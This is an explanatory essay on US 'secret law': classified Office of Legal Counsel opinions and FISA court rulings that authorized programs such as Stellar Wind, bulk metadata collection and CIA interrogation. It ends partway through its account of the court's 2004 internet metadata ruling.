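# Secret law: classified legal interpretations that authorize intelligence programs

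## What secret law is and who makes it

Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which Congress passed after the September 11, 2001, attacks, let the US government obtain business records "relevant" to a terrorism investigation. Starting in 2006, a court that meets in secret issued classified rulings that interpreted "relevant" to cover the phone records of nearly every American.

Such rules are called secret law. Dakota Rudesill, a law professor at Ohio State University, defined the term as "legal authorities that require compliance" but that the government has classified or otherwise withheld from the public. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) quoted this definition when it announced Rudesill's article. Elizabeth Goitein (2016), in *The New Era of Secret Law*, a study for the Brennan Center for Justice at New York University, arrived at a similar definition by defining "secret" and "law"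 separately. For Goitein, a pronouncement is law, whatever its form, if the government treats it as binding and it sets a standard for future conduct. A court opinion or a lawyer's memorandum can therefore qualify as well as a statute. The law is secret if the public cannot read it. Goitein counted law as secret even if the executive branch had shown it to a few members of Congress, arguing that legislators have less reason to press the executive when their constituents are not watching.

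The term "secret law" is easily applied too broadly. Much of what an intelligence agency hides is fact, such as whom it is watching and with what equipment, and hiding facts leaves the law itself public. A sealed warrant is not secret law either, although a judge issues it behind closed doors. *Secret Law* (Manes, 2018) marks the boundary by noting that people accept that a judge may seal one search warrant, but would not accept secrecy for the constitutional doctrines and statutes that govern when the judge may grant it. The text of Section 215 was public, but the interpretation that governed the agency's conduct was classified, so a citizen who read the statute carefully would have been misinformed. A classified reading of a public statute is a secret interpretation, and it is the form of secret law that matters most for intelligence programs.

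Rudesill argued, in an abstract reprinted by the research blog beSpacific, that the constitutional norm against secret law is stronger than the norm against secret fact. But the two can be hard to separate. Legal opinions often mix analysis with operational detail, and sometimes the legal conclusion itself reveals the fact. Anyone who learns that "relevant" covers everybody's phone records can guess that the government is collecting them. The executive branch defended the secrecy of the phone-records rulings for years on roughly that ground. Goitein answered that the published wiretapping statutes reveal just as much about method, and nobody proposes to classify those.

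### The public texts

Most of these interpretations concern four public texts. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) is the main US statute on intelligence surveillance. Its original design requires the government to show a special court probable cause to believe that a target is a foreign power or an agent of one. Section 215 is the records provision already described. Section 702, which Congress added to FISA in 2008, allows surveillance of foreigners abroad without individual warrants. This surveillance also collects the communications of Americans in touch with them.

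Executive Order 12333 governs intelligence activities that fall outside FISA. It permits surveillance of an American overseas only if the Attorney General determines that the person is an agent of a foreign power. But under a Justice Department opinion, a president who departs from an executive order has "modified or waived" it and need not tell the public. Senator Sheldon Whitehouse persuaded the administration to declassify that part of the opinion in 2007.

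Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026, but collection under it can continue. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) explains that the FISA court approves certifications for collection a year at a time, and the law lets collection run until the current certification expires. The court approved that certification in March, and Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, gives its last day as 17 March 2027.

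### The Office of Legal Counsel

Two bodies produce most of the secret interpretations that have become public controversies. One is the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC), which answers legal questions for the rest of the executive branch. In the foreword to its published opinions, OLC traces its authority to the Judiciary Act of 1789, which authorized the Attorney General to give legal opinions to the President and department heads on request. The Attorney General has delegated that job to OLC. Requests come from the White House Counsel, the agencies and other parts of the Justice Department. According to the Department of Justice's *Office of Legal Counsel* page, they typically concern matters that are unusually complex or important, or on which two agencies disagree.

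The power of the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) to bind those who ask for its opinions owes much to custom. A former head of OLC, whom Goitein quotes, wrote that agencies have treated such opinions as conclusive since at least the time of William Wirt, Attorney General from 1817 to 1829. The head of the office told a conference in 2015 that even advice given orally or by email is "binding by custom and practice in the executive branch". The power also rests partly on hierarchy. *Principles to Guide the Office of Legal Counsel* (2004) describes the office's determinations as binding, subject to the supervision of the Attorney General and the ultimate authority of the President.

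An agency whose head the President cannot dismiss at will is partly outside that chain of command. Before issuing an opinion for such an agency, OLC asks it to promise in writing to follow the opinion.

Officials have a self-interested reason to comply as well. As Attorney General, Michael Mukasey said that the Justice Department could not prosecute somebody for acting in reliance on an opinion from its Office of Legal Counsel (OLC). The office's *Best Practices for OLC Legal Advice and Written Opinions* (2010), a memorandum to its own lawyers, acknowledges that many of the questions it receives will probably never reach a judge, so its advice "may effectively be the final word on the controlling law".

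The same memorandum describes how a formal opinion is written. The agency requesting the opinion normally sends its own legal analysis. A deputy and a more junior lawyer research the question and write a draft, which a second deputy reviews before it goes to the head of the office and any colleagues with relevant expertise. OLC does not ordinarily circulate its drafts outside the office. The process comes closest to a contest when two agencies disagree, because each then submits a memorandum and can reply to the other. Nobody represents the people whose calls or records are at stake, and no judge takes part.

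Professional discipline takes the place of an opponent. The memorandum tells OLC's lawyers to give their best understanding of the law, to deal fairly with the arguments on every side, and not to write an advocate's defense of what the agency wants to do. It also tells them that their job includes helping the President reach lawful objectives. Harold Koh, who once worked at OLC, thought the office was "eager to please its clients", partly because clients stop consulting a lawyer who displeases them. Trevor Morrison, another former OLC lawyer, suggested that publicity may be the best motive for keeping the office independent, but classified opinions are not made public. Errors may also last. Morrison found in a 2010 study that OLC had later modified or repealed only 5.63 percent of its legal interpretations, which could be because the work was sound or because nobody was in a position to complain.

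### The FISA court

The other producer of secret law is the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (the FISA court, or FISC), which Congress created in 1978 after a Senate investigation exposed abuses by the intelligence agencies. According to the Federal Judicial Center's *Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court and Court of Review, 1978-present*, it began with seven judges. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*, the Chief Justice now designates 11 sitting federal district judges from at least seven judicial circuits. At least three must live within 20 miles of the District of Columbia. Each judge serves for up to seven years and cannot return for another term.

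The Chief Justice alone chooses the FISA court's judges, which bothered some legislators from the start. *The Power to Appoint FISA Judges* (2014), a note in a Harvard law journal, opens with Representative Allen Ertel's October 1978 objection that one person would pick the whole court, could pick people who shared his predispositions, and could keep doing so for life.

The court hears cases ex parte, with only the government present. Supporters of the 1978 act compared this to an ordinary search warrant, which a magistrate also grants without hearing from the suspect. Critics replied that a criminal search usually leads to a trial, where the defendant can challenge it, whereas foreign intelligence surveillance rarely does. The comparison was at least plausible while the court ruled only on individual targets, because the judges were applying a published standard to secret facts. James Robertson,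 who sat on the court from 2002 to 2005, could recall no written opinions from his time there except a 2002 ruling and the decision on its appeal, both published.

In 2004, the administration of George W. Bush began asking the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court to approve whole programs, including bulk collection, which gathers records without limiting them to particular suspects. To rule on a program, a judge has to interpret the statute, and that interpretation will apply to millions of people who are not before the court. Section 702 made program review a permanent part of the court's work, since the court now approves the annual certifications and the procedures that go with them.

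Appeals go to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court of Review (FISCR), whose three judges are also designated by the Chief Justice. Its basic jurisdiction is to review denials. A judge who denies an application must give written reasons, and the government may not take the same application to another judge on the lower court. If the government asks for review, the sealed record goes to the FISCR. If the government loses again, it can petition the Supreme Court. When a judge grants an ordinary application, no one present has a reason to appeal.

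Congress has since added some ways around this gap:

- The FISA court must refer a question of law to the FISCR if it judges that the question warrants review, and the FISCR can in turn certify questions to the Supreme Court.
- The court must appoint an amicus curiae, an outside expert with a security clearance, when an application presents a novel or significant interpretation of the law, unless it finds the appointment inappropriate. A similar rule covers Section 702 certifications.
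- For traditional surveillance applications that target an American, the presiding judge designates lawyers to write an analysis of the application's weaknesses.

These are real improvements over a hearing where only the government argues. But an amicus may address only the issues the court identifies, and has no right to information the government can claim as privileged. The judges also keep much of the control, since they decide whether a legal interpretation is novel enough to need an amicus and whether their own ruling should be reviewed.

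### Who classifies an opinion

A presidential executive order allows authorized officials to classify information if its unauthorized disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security. For OLC opinions, the office's 2010 memorandum states that "declassification decisions are made by the classifying agency, not OLC", so the agency that requested an opinion may also control whether anyone else can read it. The Director of National Intelligence conducts the declassification review of significant FISA court opinions, so the executive branch, which was the only party at most of the hearings, also has the main say over what is released.

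OLC also withholds some unclassified opinions to protect internal deliberations or the confidentiality of legal advice. It says it presumes that significant opinions should be public, and its lawyers weigh each one against these exceptions after consulting the interested agencies.

### How much of it exists

Secret law is hard to count because even the titles of the documents may be classified. The Brennan Center tried in 2016, mainly by asking for the government's own lists under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone request government records.

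OLC released a heavily redacted chart listing 93 items from 2002 to 2009. Eleven were drafts, outlines or informal lists, and the other 82 were finished opinions, memoranda and letters. Only eight of those 82 entries were legible. Goitein concluded that at least 74 documents remained entirely classified, on subjects that included intelligence activities, interrogation and the law of armed conflict. She allowed that some of them may merely apply settled standards to new facts, so fewer than 74 may contain new interpretations of law.

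Goitein combined the chart with other OLC lists and estimated that 20 percent of the office's opinions from 1998 to 2013 were classified (135 classified, 529 unclassified). Nine of the lists were so redacted that she could not tell whether they repeated items from the chart, so she assumed they did wherever possible. If none of them did, there would be 162 classified opinions, or about 23 percent of the total. Even that figure would be low, because OLC's regular register omits opinions at the highest level of classification and much of the office's advice never becomes a written opinion.

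The figure for the FISA court comes from the Justice Department. After the Brennan Center obtained redacted versions of the Attorney General's reports to Congress, the department went beyond what FOIA required and estimated that 25 to 30 significant opinions and orders issued between mid-2003 and mid-2013 were still classified. The government also judged which opinions counted as significant. By the center's reading, at most 19 significant ones from the same decade were public. The Brennan Center for Justice's *New Report* (2016), which announced the findings, therefore said that most of the significant case law from before the intelligence contractor Edward Snowden exposed the phone-records program in 2013 was still secret. The department reported fewer than five still-classified significant opinions from the two years after June 2013 and none after June 2015, though many of the released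 ones carried redactions.

These numbers include nothing written in the past decade, and any release since 2016 would reduce the backlog. OLC has released more lists of opinions since then, but a list of titles is a poor guide to how much classified law is in force.

Congress makes secret law too. Around the War of 1812, it passed three statutes on the occupation of Florida and left them unpublished until 1818. Today, committees attach classified annexes to their reports on intelligence and defense bills, and the bills give parts of those annexes legal force by referring to them. Rudesill counted 124 such provisions in 68 statutes since 1977. Many set budgets and staff numbers, but some go further. *The Washington Post* reported that one annex barred the government from moving the drone strike program from the CIA to the Defense Department. The House and Senate generally do not vote on the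 annexes themselves.

The executive branch also makes international agreements that it does not publish. State Department indexes, which the Brennan Center obtained through a lawsuit, list 807 of them from 2004 to 2014, or 42 percent of all agreements in those years. The center called these agreements secret, which is probably an overstatement, because the law allows the department to leave agreements unpublished for several reasons and requires it to provide a copy on request unless the reason is national security. Staff of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee estimated in 2009 that between 5 and 15 percent of executive agreements were classified.

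## How a Justice Department memo authorizes a secret program

The best-documented case of an OLC opinion supporting a classified program is the President's Surveillance Program, code-named Stellar Wind. Between October 2001 and February 2007, the National Security Agency (NSA) intercepted some international calls and emails without a warrant under the program. It also collected metadata in bulk (records about communications, such as the numbers, times and durations of calls, without the content). The *Unclassified Report on the President's Surveillance Program* (2009), by the inspectors general of the Justice and Defense Departments, the CIA, the NSA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, describes how the White House set up the program and how Justice Department lawyers came to doubt it. The Justice Department's inspector general also wrote a longer classified account,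 *Review of the Department of Justice's Involvement with the President's Surveillance Program* (2009). The inspector general's office released a redacted version in 2015, after *The New York Times* sued for it.

### The order came before the opinion

Soon after September 11, Vice President Dick Cheney asked, through the Director of Central Intelligence, whether the NSA could do more against terrorism. Michael Hayden, the NSA's director, answered that it could not without new authority, and then worked out what would be useful if it had that authority. FISA was the obstacle. According to a draft report by the NSA Office of the Inspector General (2009), the agency had proposed in 1999 to trace chains of contacts through metadata while masking American phone numbers, but Justice Department lawyers replied that FISA did not permit it.

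The government could have asked Congress to change the law. The House intelligence committee was already seeking help with an amendment that would let the President order surveillance without court approval. On 20 September 2001, the NSA's general counsel asked the White House Counsel, Alberto Gonzales, whether the idea had merit. The NSA's inspector general found no record of an answer. Anecdotal evidence suggested officials feared that a public debate would reveal sources and methods.

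Instead David Addington, Cheney's counsel, drafted a presidential order, and George W. Bush signed it on 4 October 2001. The order let the NSA intercept a communication if there was probable cause to believe that one party was engaged in international terrorism. It also let the NSA acquire metadata if one party was abroad or if no party was known to be a US citizen, which the agency took as permission to collect metadata in bulk. Read literally, the order also covered the content of calls between two people inside the United States. Hayden told Addington that he did not want the NSA, a foreign intelligence agency, intercepting those calls, and Addington narrowed the next version.

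Each order ran for roughly 30 to 45 days, and Bush signed 43 of them. For every renewal, intelligence analysts wrote a threat assessment, OLC considered whether the threat still made warrantless searches reasonable, and the Attorney General normally certified the order's "form and legality". The first analysts did not know what their assessments were for. An aide to the Director of Central Intelligence added a closing paragraph stating that the terrorists could and would strike the United States again. He told the inspectors general that a senior White House official had originally given him that paragraph. The analysts who took over in 2005 knew what the assessments were for and called their work the "scary memos". They also said the evidence of a threat was overwhelming, and the inspector general who reviewed their work thought the process reasonable.

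John Ashcroft, the Attorney General, certified the first order on the day he learned of the program. An adviser, Daniel Levin, told the Justice Department's inspector general that Ashcroft said somebody had "pushed" the order in front of him and told him to sign. This account is secondhand, because Ashcroft did not give an interview. When he signed, OLC had not yet written an opinion on the program. John Yoo, a deputy in the office, had written two memos about a "hypothetical" surveillance program, and Gonzales argued that these were enough because Yoo had found even broader surveillance lawful. Yoo's first opinion on Stellar Wind is dated 2 November 2001, almost four weeks after the NSA began work.

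### Yoo's argument

On the first page of *Constitutionality of Expanded Electronic Surveillance Techniques Against Terrorists* (2001), Yoo warned Ashcroft that the memo had not gone through OLC's usual editing and review, because the subject was sensitive and time was short. He then had to deal with two legal obstacles. One was Executive Order 12333. Yoo thought the program complied with it, and added that if it did not, the President had simply waived the order. FISA was harder, because a president cannot waive a statute. Yoo reasoned in these steps:

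1. The program goes beyond what FISA allows. Some of the interceptions could probably have qualified for a warrant, but the FISA court was unlikely to approve surveillance this broad.
2. The Constitution gives the President power to conduct searches without a warrant to protect national security. Several federal appeals courts had recognized this power, and OLC had asserted it in 1980 and 1995, under Democratic presidents.
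3. Congress can no more take this power away than it can direct troops in battle. If FISA were the only lawful route to foreign intelligence surveillance, it would therefore be unconstitutional.
4. Courts prefer a reading of a statute that avoids a constitutional conflict. Unless Congress clearly stated that it meant to restrict the President, FISA should be read as a "safe harbor": surveillance with a FISA warrant is presumptively lawful, but the President may also act without one.
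5. The remaining test is the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches. Yoo compared intercepting an international call to searching a traveler at the border, and argued that no government interest outweighs preventing another attack.

The appeals court rulings are the strongest part of the argument, but they only weakly support its third step. All the wiretaps in those cases took place before FISA, so the judges were deciding what a president could do when Congress had not legislated. They did not decide whether Congress could impose limits.

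The fourth step depends on a claim about FISA's text, and here Yoo's argument was much weaker. Congress had provided that FISA and the criminal wiretap law were the "exclusive means" of conducting electronic surveillance. The blog emptywheel, in *The Yoo "Exclusivity" Opinion* (2008), set that clause beside Yoo's sentence about the missing clear statement. Yoo knew of the claim to exclusivity, since he wrote that FISA "purports to be the exclusive statutory means". The word "statutory" is revealing because the legislators who settled FISA's final text had chosen a version of the clause without it. They explained in their 1978 conference report that they meant to limit the President's own powers too, though they conceded that the Supreme Court might one day disagree.

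Yoo did not mention another section of FISA, which lets the President conduct surveillance without a court order for 15 days after a declaration of war. This exception would have no purpose if the statute did not apply in wartime, and the 15-day limit suggests that Congress expected presidents to return to the court or ask for new legislation.

He also left out *Youngstown*, the 1952 case in which the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills to keep up production for the Korean War. Justice Robert Jackson wrote there that a president's power is at its "lowest ebb" when he acts against the will of Congress. In his book *War by Other Means* (2006), Yoo defended leaving Jackson's opinion out of his wartime advice by saying that OLC, under several administrations, had thought it irrelevant to foreign affairs and national security. He also argued that the case was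 about a domestic labor dispute and did not address intelligence tactics in war. That is a respectable reason for distinguishing *Youngstown*, but Yoo's readers needed to see the case to judge his reasoning, especially since nobody was going to file an opposing brief.

In a newspaper article answering the inspectors general in July 2009, Yoo called FISA an obsolete law, written without a war against an international terrorist organization in mind. He may have been right that it was badly suited to the threat, but that is an argument for amending the statute, or for claiming that the Constitution overrides it. It does not show that Congress had failed to speak clearly. Without the fourth step, the memo rests only on the assertion that the President may disregard an act of Congress. Presidents have made that assertion openly before, which allowed Congress to respond, but in this case the public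 did not know that the President had made it.

The Washington Post (2008) reported that the Justice Department told senators it no longer relied on this reading, after Senator Sheldon Whitehouse had a sentence of Yoo's analysis declassified. Whitehouse said OLC had produced theories that "would never survive the light of day". In January 2009 Steven Bradbury, who then ran OLC, wrote that the same claim in another of Yoo's memos was "not supported by convincing reasoning".

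### Who could read the memo

A second OLC lawyer would probably have raised these objections in 2001, but Bush personally decided which lawyers could know of the program. By the time Yoo left in May 2003, Bush had cleared only three Justice Department officials outside the FBI: Ashcroft, Yoo and James Baker, whose office prepared applications to the FISA court. Jay Bybee, who supervised Yoo as head of OLC for most of that time, learned about Yoo's work from the press. Ashcroft asked the White House to clear his deputy and his chief of staff, but it never did.

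The NSA's lawyers could not read the opinion either. Robert Deitz, the agency's general counsel, asked for a copy a few weeks after the first order. Addington refused but read him "a paragraph or two" over a secure telephone line. When the NSA's inspector general asked for Yoo's opinions for an audit in late 2003, Addington refused again. Jack Goldsmith, who had become head of OLC that October, told the Justice Department's inspector general that he found this "shocking". The NSA was departing from its ordinary practice, and he thought its lawyers might have caught mistakes early.

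An NSA lawyer responsible for operations saw no need to read the memo, because what mattered to him was whether the Justice Department was comfortable. Deitz had told Hayden that the program was legal the day after Bush signed the first order, and Hayden passed the assurance on to his staff. The NSA's lawyers never wrote down their reasons. Everybody in the chain could point to a more senior lawyer, and the most senior one had signed on 4 October without a written analysis of the program.

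Gonzales said it was up to Ashcroft to decide what advice Ashcroft needed. Gonzales also said he never sensed that the lack of cleared staff had made the department's advice worse. Yoo did not speak to the inspectors general, but he had told a colleague in 2001 that he had been instructed to work alone, so he may not have chosen the arrangement. The Justice Department's inspector general called it "extraordinary and inappropriate" to rely on one lawyer, and concluded that the lack of review had contributed to an analysis that was at least "factually flawed".

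Meredith Fuchs, general counsel of the National Security Archive, a research organization that had sued for the memos, saw these findings as a reason for the government to publish such opinions. In *National Security Inspectors General Release Critique of Warrantless Surveillance Program* (2009), the organization quoted her as saying that publication would prevent a repetition. The events of 2003 only partly support that view. They show how much difference a second reader made, but the lawyers who found the flaws worked inside the government and had clearances.

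### The second reading

Patrick Philbin, another OLC deputy, took over from Yoo in late May 2003. Addington told him that someone had to review the threat assessments and advise Ashcroft on renewals, and Philbin did not expect the job to take much time. He read Yoo's opinions anyway and noticed that they omitted the 15-day exception. Then he found mistakes in Yoo's summary of how the program operated. Philbin had practiced telecommunications law, and he went to the NSA three times that summer to learn what it was actually collecting.

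In August Philbin told Ashcroft that the reasoning was defective but the conclusions were probably right, so Ashcroft could keep signing while Philbin wrote a new opinion. Philbin wanted help from Goldsmith, the new head of OLC. Addington would have been happy to leave Goldsmith out, but relented after Philbin argued that an opinion without Goldsmith's signature would lack credibility. On 17 November Addington briefed Goldsmith for about five minutes. Goldsmith said afterwards, "That doesn't seem so bad," but he changed his mind after three weeks of study.

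An OLC opinion covers only the conduct that its author describes. On 5 March 2004 Gonzales asked for a letter confirming that Yoo's opinions "covered the program". Goldsmith, Philbin and James Comey, the new Deputy Attorney General, reread the opinions and concluded that Yoo had not accurately described some of the NSA's activities other than the interception of international calls and emails that Bush later acknowledged. Ashcroft had been certifying orders for those activities for more than two years without an opinion that supported them. He later wrote that he had done so on a "misimpression" of the activities.

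### March 2004

The current order was due to expire on 11 March. On 4 March Ashcroft agreed with Comey's assessment of the legal problems. Within hours Ashcroft was in hospital with severe pancreatitis, and Comey became Acting Attorney General. Over the next few days Comey, Goldsmith and Philbin told the White House that parts of the program had to change or stop. Gonzales proposed a "30-day bridge" to keep the program running until Ashcroft recovered, but Goldsmith refused. Cheney warned Comey that refusing to sign would put "thousands" of lives at risk. The inspectors general later reported that many officials valued the program, but the Justice Department's inspector general concluded that the information it produced had generally played a limited role in the FBI's counterterrorism work.

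On the evening of 10 March, Gonzales and Andrew Card, the President's chief of staff, took the renewal to Ashcroft's bed in intensive care. Comey, Goldsmith and Philbin arrived first. By Comey's account, Ashcroft repeated the legal objections and then said that it did not matter, because Comey was the Attorney General now. Card later told Robert Mueller, the director of the FBI, that he and Gonzales had not known about the transfer of authority. Card's claim is hard to reconcile with Goldsmith's memo of 5 March on Ashcroft's incapacity, which listed Gonzales as a recipient.

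Bush renewed the program the next morning without the Justice Department's certification, and Gonzales certified the order in Ashcroft's place. The order explicitly asserted that the President's power as Commander in Chief overrode any conflicting law, including FISA. It also stated that the Attorney General had previously approved the same activities. Later orders omitted that statement after Ashcroft complained.

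By custom, OLC opinions bind the executive branch, but this episode showed that they do not bind the President. Goldsmith himself advised Comey that Bush's legal determination bound the whole executive branch, and Comey decided not to order the FBI out of the program. When Comey objected in writing on 16 March, Gonzales replied that the President had already "addressed definitively" what the law meant.

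Comey and Goldsmith drafted resignation letters, and Mueller wrote by hand that he would have to resign if the President ordered the FBI to continue without further legal advice from the Attorney General. Comey and Mueller both met with Bush on 12 March. Comey got the impression that nobody had fully told Bush about the legal objections, although Bush's staff had known of them for weeks. On 17 March Bush decided to stop or change the activities that the department could not support.

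The blog emptywheel, in *2009 Draft NSA IG Report Makes No Mention of One Illegal Practice* (2013), quoted an NSA account of one of these changes. On 19 March Bush withdrew the NSA's authority to collect internet metadata in bulk, and the agency stopped a week later. The NSA and the Justice Department immediately began trying to restore the collection, this time with a FISA court order.

### The replacement theory

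Goldsmith and Philbin finished their 108-page opinion on 6 May 2004. It relied on a statute that Congress had passed a week after September 11, which authorized the President to use "all necessary and appropriate force" against those responsible. They reasoned that intercepting an enemy's messages has always been part of fighting a war, so Congress had authorized that too. FISA prohibits surveillance "except as authorized by statute", and they read the authorization of force as such a statute.

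Goldsmith (2004) also made two fallback arguments. The first was that even if the authorization of force did not clearly permit the surveillance, it was ambiguous enough for him to read it that way and avoid a constitutional conflict. The second was that if FISA still prohibited the surveillance, FISA was unconstitutional as applied to intercepting enemy communications in this conflict. Yoo had relied on much the same constitutional claim, but Goldsmith used it last and limited it to targeted surveillance of al-Qaeda and its affiliates.

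The new theory was better because it relied on something Congress had done, but it also had problems. The authorization of force does not mention surveillance, and when Congress amended FISA in the Patriot Act in October 2001, it kept the requirement for a court order. FISA allows surveillance without a court order for only 15 days after a formal declaration of war, so it would be odd for a general authorization of force to allow it for years. The Justice Department answered in a public white paper in 2006 that the 15 days were meant to give Congress time to pass wartime legislation, and that the authorization of force was such legislation.

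Supreme Court rulings supported arguments on both sides. In *Hamdi v. Rumsfeld* (2004), the court held that the authorization of force allowed the military to detain enemy fighters, although the text does not mention detention. *STELLAR WIND* (2004), an OLC memo from July of that year, examined what this meant for the program. In *Hamdan v. Rumsfeld* (2006), the court refused to read the same authorization as overriding statutory limits on military trials.

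Almost nobody outside the government could follow this exchange of theories at the time. In December 2005, after *The New York Times* revealed the interception of international calls, Bush acknowledged it. The government released a heavily redacted copy of Yoo's memo in March 2011, as emptywheel's *Newly Released OLC Opinion Reveals How Yoo Relied on Eliminating Fourth Amendment* (2011) reported, and a much fuller one in 2018.

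### What a memo does for those who rely on it

Surveillance that violates FISA is a crime, so NSA employees had reason to care whether the Attorney General had approved the program. The law did not require him to sign Bush's orders, but Gonzales told the inspectors general that the signature reassured the NSA, which was doing something new, and the private companies that were helping. He said it would also have political value if Congress or an inspector general ever investigated.

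OLC's assurance that a program is lawful gives officials a practical defense against prosecution. Courts have held that the government may not convict a person for conduct that a responsible official told him was lawful, if he reasonably relied on that advice. Goldsmith later described OLC's power as the power to hand out get-out-of-jail-free cards. The defense covers only what the opinion describes, and it is weaker if the official had reason to know that the advice was wrong. Soldiers and intelligence officers cannot research constitutional law before carrying out an order, and without this protection they might refuse lawful orders. OLC's later classified memos on drone strikes and on attacks on suspected drug boats serve the same purpose.

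The companies could not read the legal opinions themselves, but the government sent them letters of assurance at regular intervals. According to an October 2007 Senate Intelligence Committee report, every letter stated that the President had authorized the activities, and all but one stated that the Attorney General had determined them to be lawful. The remaining letter, which covered less than 60 days, cited the White House Counsel's determination instead. This fits the order that Gonzales certified in March 2004.

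After the program became public, customers brought about 40 lawsuits against the companies. Federal law already protected a company that had a court order, or a written certification from the Attorney General that no warrant was necessary and that the request met every statutory requirement. In July 2008 Congress loosened these requirements in the FISA Amendments Act. A court now had to dismiss a case if the Attorney General certified, with substantial evidence, that the company had received a written request stating that the President had authorized the activity and that it had been "determined to be lawful". The act did not specify who had to make that determination or require it to be correct.

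Supporters of immunity argued that the companies had acted in good faith during an emergency and would hesitate to help next time if they could be sued for trusting the government. The companies had a good case for blaming the government, but large telephone companies employ lawyers who know the wiretap laws, which Congress had written partly to make companies demand the right paperwork. The immunity also ended the lawsuits in which a judge might have ruled on the program itself. Federal appeals judges upheld the immunity in 2011.

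### The interrogation memos

OLC's opinions on interrogation gave CIA officers the same kind of protection for more violent conduct. A federal statute makes it a crime for an official to torture a prisoner abroad, and defines torture as an act specifically intended to cause "severe physical or mental pain or suffering". In a memo of 1 August 2002, which Yoo largely drafted and Bybee signed, OLC advised that physical pain was "severe" only if it was as intense as the pain of organ failure, impairment of bodily function or death. Mental harm had to last months or years. OLC also argued in the memo that the statute would be unconstitutional if it interfered with interrogations ordered by the Commander in Chief. In a second memo that day, OLC approved ten techniques for use on one prisoner, including waterboarding, in which interrogators pour water over a cloth on the prisoner's face to produce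 the sensation of drowning.

The lawyers had taken their definition of severe pain from statutes on health benefits, which list it among the signs of a medical emergency. Hospitals and insurers use those statutes to determine when a patient needs urgent treatment, and the statutes do not establish how much pain counts as severe. Yoo defended the definition by saying that Congress had not defined "severe" and that the CIA needed a clear line.

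Secrecy explains these errors less well than it explains those in the surveillance memo. The Justice Department's inspector general noted that at least three OLC lawyers, among them Bybee and Philbin, had worked with Yoo on the interrogation program's legal analysis or supervised it. Yoo also regularly consulted lawyers from the department's Criminal Division and from other agencies. More lawyers were cleared to read this opinion and it was still bad, perhaps because they all worked for the government that wanted its conclusion.

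Publicity had a quicker effect. As Goitein recounted, *The Washington Post* revealed the main August 2002 memo on 8 June 2004. Goldsmith withdrew it later that month, but he did not withdraw the approval of the specific techniques. He had already told the Pentagon in December 2003 to stop relying on a similar memo that Yoo had written for the military. In December 2004 his successor, Levin, published a replacement that rejected the comparison with organ failure. But Levin added in a footnote that the conclusions of OLC's earlier opinions on the treatment of detainees would have been the same under his standard. Yoo cited the footnote as proof that the change was made for appearances.

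Events partly support his view. In May 2005 Bradbury signed three more classified memos, advising that the CIA's techniques, including waterboarding, remained lawful even when combined. That month he also issued guidance telling OLC's lawyers to subject their opinions to rigorous peer review. The executive branch did not abandon the memos until January 2009, when President Barack Obama ordered officials to stop relying on them.

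The Justice Department's ethics office, the Office of Professional Responsibility, spent about five years investigating the memos. In July 2009 it concluded that Yoo had committed intentional professional misconduct and that Bybee had acted in reckless disregard of his duty to give candid advice. It recommended referring both to their state bars. David Margolis, the department's senior career lawyer, overruled it in January 2010. He thought both men had used poor judgment and the memos had significant flaws, but he found that the investigators had not identified a clear standard the two had knowingly broken. He also believed Yoo had sincerely held his extreme view of presidential power. The department made no referrals. When the ethics office tried to examine the surveillance opinions in 2006, Bush at first refused to give its lawyers clearances.

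In the Detainee Treatment Act of 2005, Congress gave Americans who carried out officially authorized interrogations of suspected terrorists a legal defense if they did not know that the practices were unlawful and a person of ordinary sense would not have known either. Reliance on a lawyer's advice counts in their favor. In 2006 Congress extended this protection back to September 11, 2001. In 2009 Attorney General Eric Holder announced that the department would not prosecute anyone who had acted in good faith within OLC's guidance. A special prosecutor examined cases in which interrogators might have exceeded that guidance, including two deaths, and closed the last of them in 2012 without charges.

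## How the surveillance court gave public statutes new meanings

The FISA court took over authorizing the main parts of Stellar Wind one at a time: internet metadata in July 2004, phone records in May 2006, and the content of international calls and emails in January 2007. This was an improvement on presidential orders, because a judge now set written rules and could refuse requests. But FISA did not mention collecting data in bulk, so the government had to argue that provisions it had previously used against particular people also allowed bulk collection.

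### How the court hears an application

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014) describes the court's procedure. The board is an independent, bipartisan agency within the executive branch, and it had access to classified rulings. According to the report, the Justice Department normally sends the court a draft application at least a week before it wants a decision. A lawyer on the court's staff checks the draft, telephones the department with questions and writes an analysis for the judge on duty. The judge then indicates whether he or she is inclined to approve the application, change it, hold a hearing or refuse. The department files a final version only after hearing this, and sometimes it files nothing.

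The surveillance court's very high approval rate is a poor measure of how strict it is. By the court's own count, its questions led to substantive changes in 24.4 percent of matters from July to September 2013. Judges approve ordinary criminal wiretaps at an even higher rate.

When an application raises a new legal question, the court's rules require the government to say so and submit a memorandum on it. The government therefore writes the only brief on whether it has read the statute correctly. The court's staff lawyers look for flaws in the brief but do not argue the other side. Robertson, the former FISA judge, told the board that judges often find one brief convincing "until we read the other side". Other former judges said they were comfortable hearing only the government on individual targets, but would have liked to hear opposing views on whole programs. Congress did not provide for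 outside advisers until 2015, so none took part in the rulings of 2004, 2006 and 2007.

### Internet metadata and the pen register

A pen register was originally a device that recorded the numbers dialed from a telephone. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the Supreme Court held that police did not need a warrant to use one, because callers knowingly give those numbers to the phone company. FISA let the government use a pen register if it obtained a court order and certified that the information was relevant to an ongoing terrorism investigation. Lawfare's *Problems with the FISC's Newly-Declassified Opinion on Bulk Collection of Internet Metadata* pointed out that this provision does very little to protect privacy.

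The Patriot Act had updated the definition of a pen register for the internet. It could now be any "device or process" that recorded "dialing, routing, addressing, or signaling information", as long as it did not capture the contents of a message. In 2004 the government asked to use this provision to collect email metadata in bulk, including the sender, recipients, date and time. It argued that analysts find unknown terrorists by tracing the contacts of known ones, and that they can trace past contacts only if somebody has kept the records. In a later application, the Department of Justice argued that terrorists hide their messages among huge numbers of innocent ones.

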